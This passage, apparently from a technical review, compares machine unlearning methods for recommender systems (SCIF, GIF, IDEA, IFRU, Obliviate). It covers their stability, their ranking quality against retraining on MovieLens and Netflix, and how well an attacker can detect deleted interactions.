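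SCIF's results depended on added safeguards. In an earlier test by the same group, *Towards a Real-World Aligned Benchmark for Unlearning in Recommender Systems* (2025), SCIF did badly on grocery data until the researchers capped the size of each update. ERASE uses such a cap for all four influence-based methods, along with damping or a similar penalty. Even so, a method called GIF diverged in four of the six main tests to which it applied, and another called IDEA diverged in three of six. GIF approximates the inverse Hessian with the same kind of series as Koh and Liang's stochastic solver, and that series diverges when curvature is negative or too large. SCIF uses conjugate gradients and never diverged.

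*Obliviate* (2026) avoids second derivatives by estimating curvature with Fisher information. This measure comes from products of first derivatives, so it cannot be negative.

A less favourable comparison comes from Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Explain, Then Forget*, who were testing a rival method. They deleted 1% of the data from an MF model that learns to rank liked items above others. The hit rate is the share of users with at least one relevant item in their top ten:

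| Method | MovieLens 1M, hit rate | MovieLens 1M, NDCG | Netflix, hit rate | Netflix, NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 0.74 | 0.24 | 0.78 | 0.16 |
| SCIF | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.07 |
| IFRU | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.09 |

IFRU matched retraining almost perfectly in 2023, and these hit rates are far lower than that result would suggest. The different loss may explain part of the gap, and updates that were too large could have caused similar damage. The disagreement remains unresolved because ERASE, the independent benchmark, did not include IFRU.

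The rival method does not change the model's parameters. It edits the history that the model receives to estimate how much the deleted interaction contributed to each item on the user's list, then lowers the scores of the affected items. This takes seconds and preserves ranking quality, but the model keeps everything it learned from the deleted data, including what it uses for other people's recommendations. In a test on MovieLens 1M with the same MF model, an attacker who could see the scores before and after adjustment identified deleted interactions with 68% accuracy, compared with 51% after retraining.
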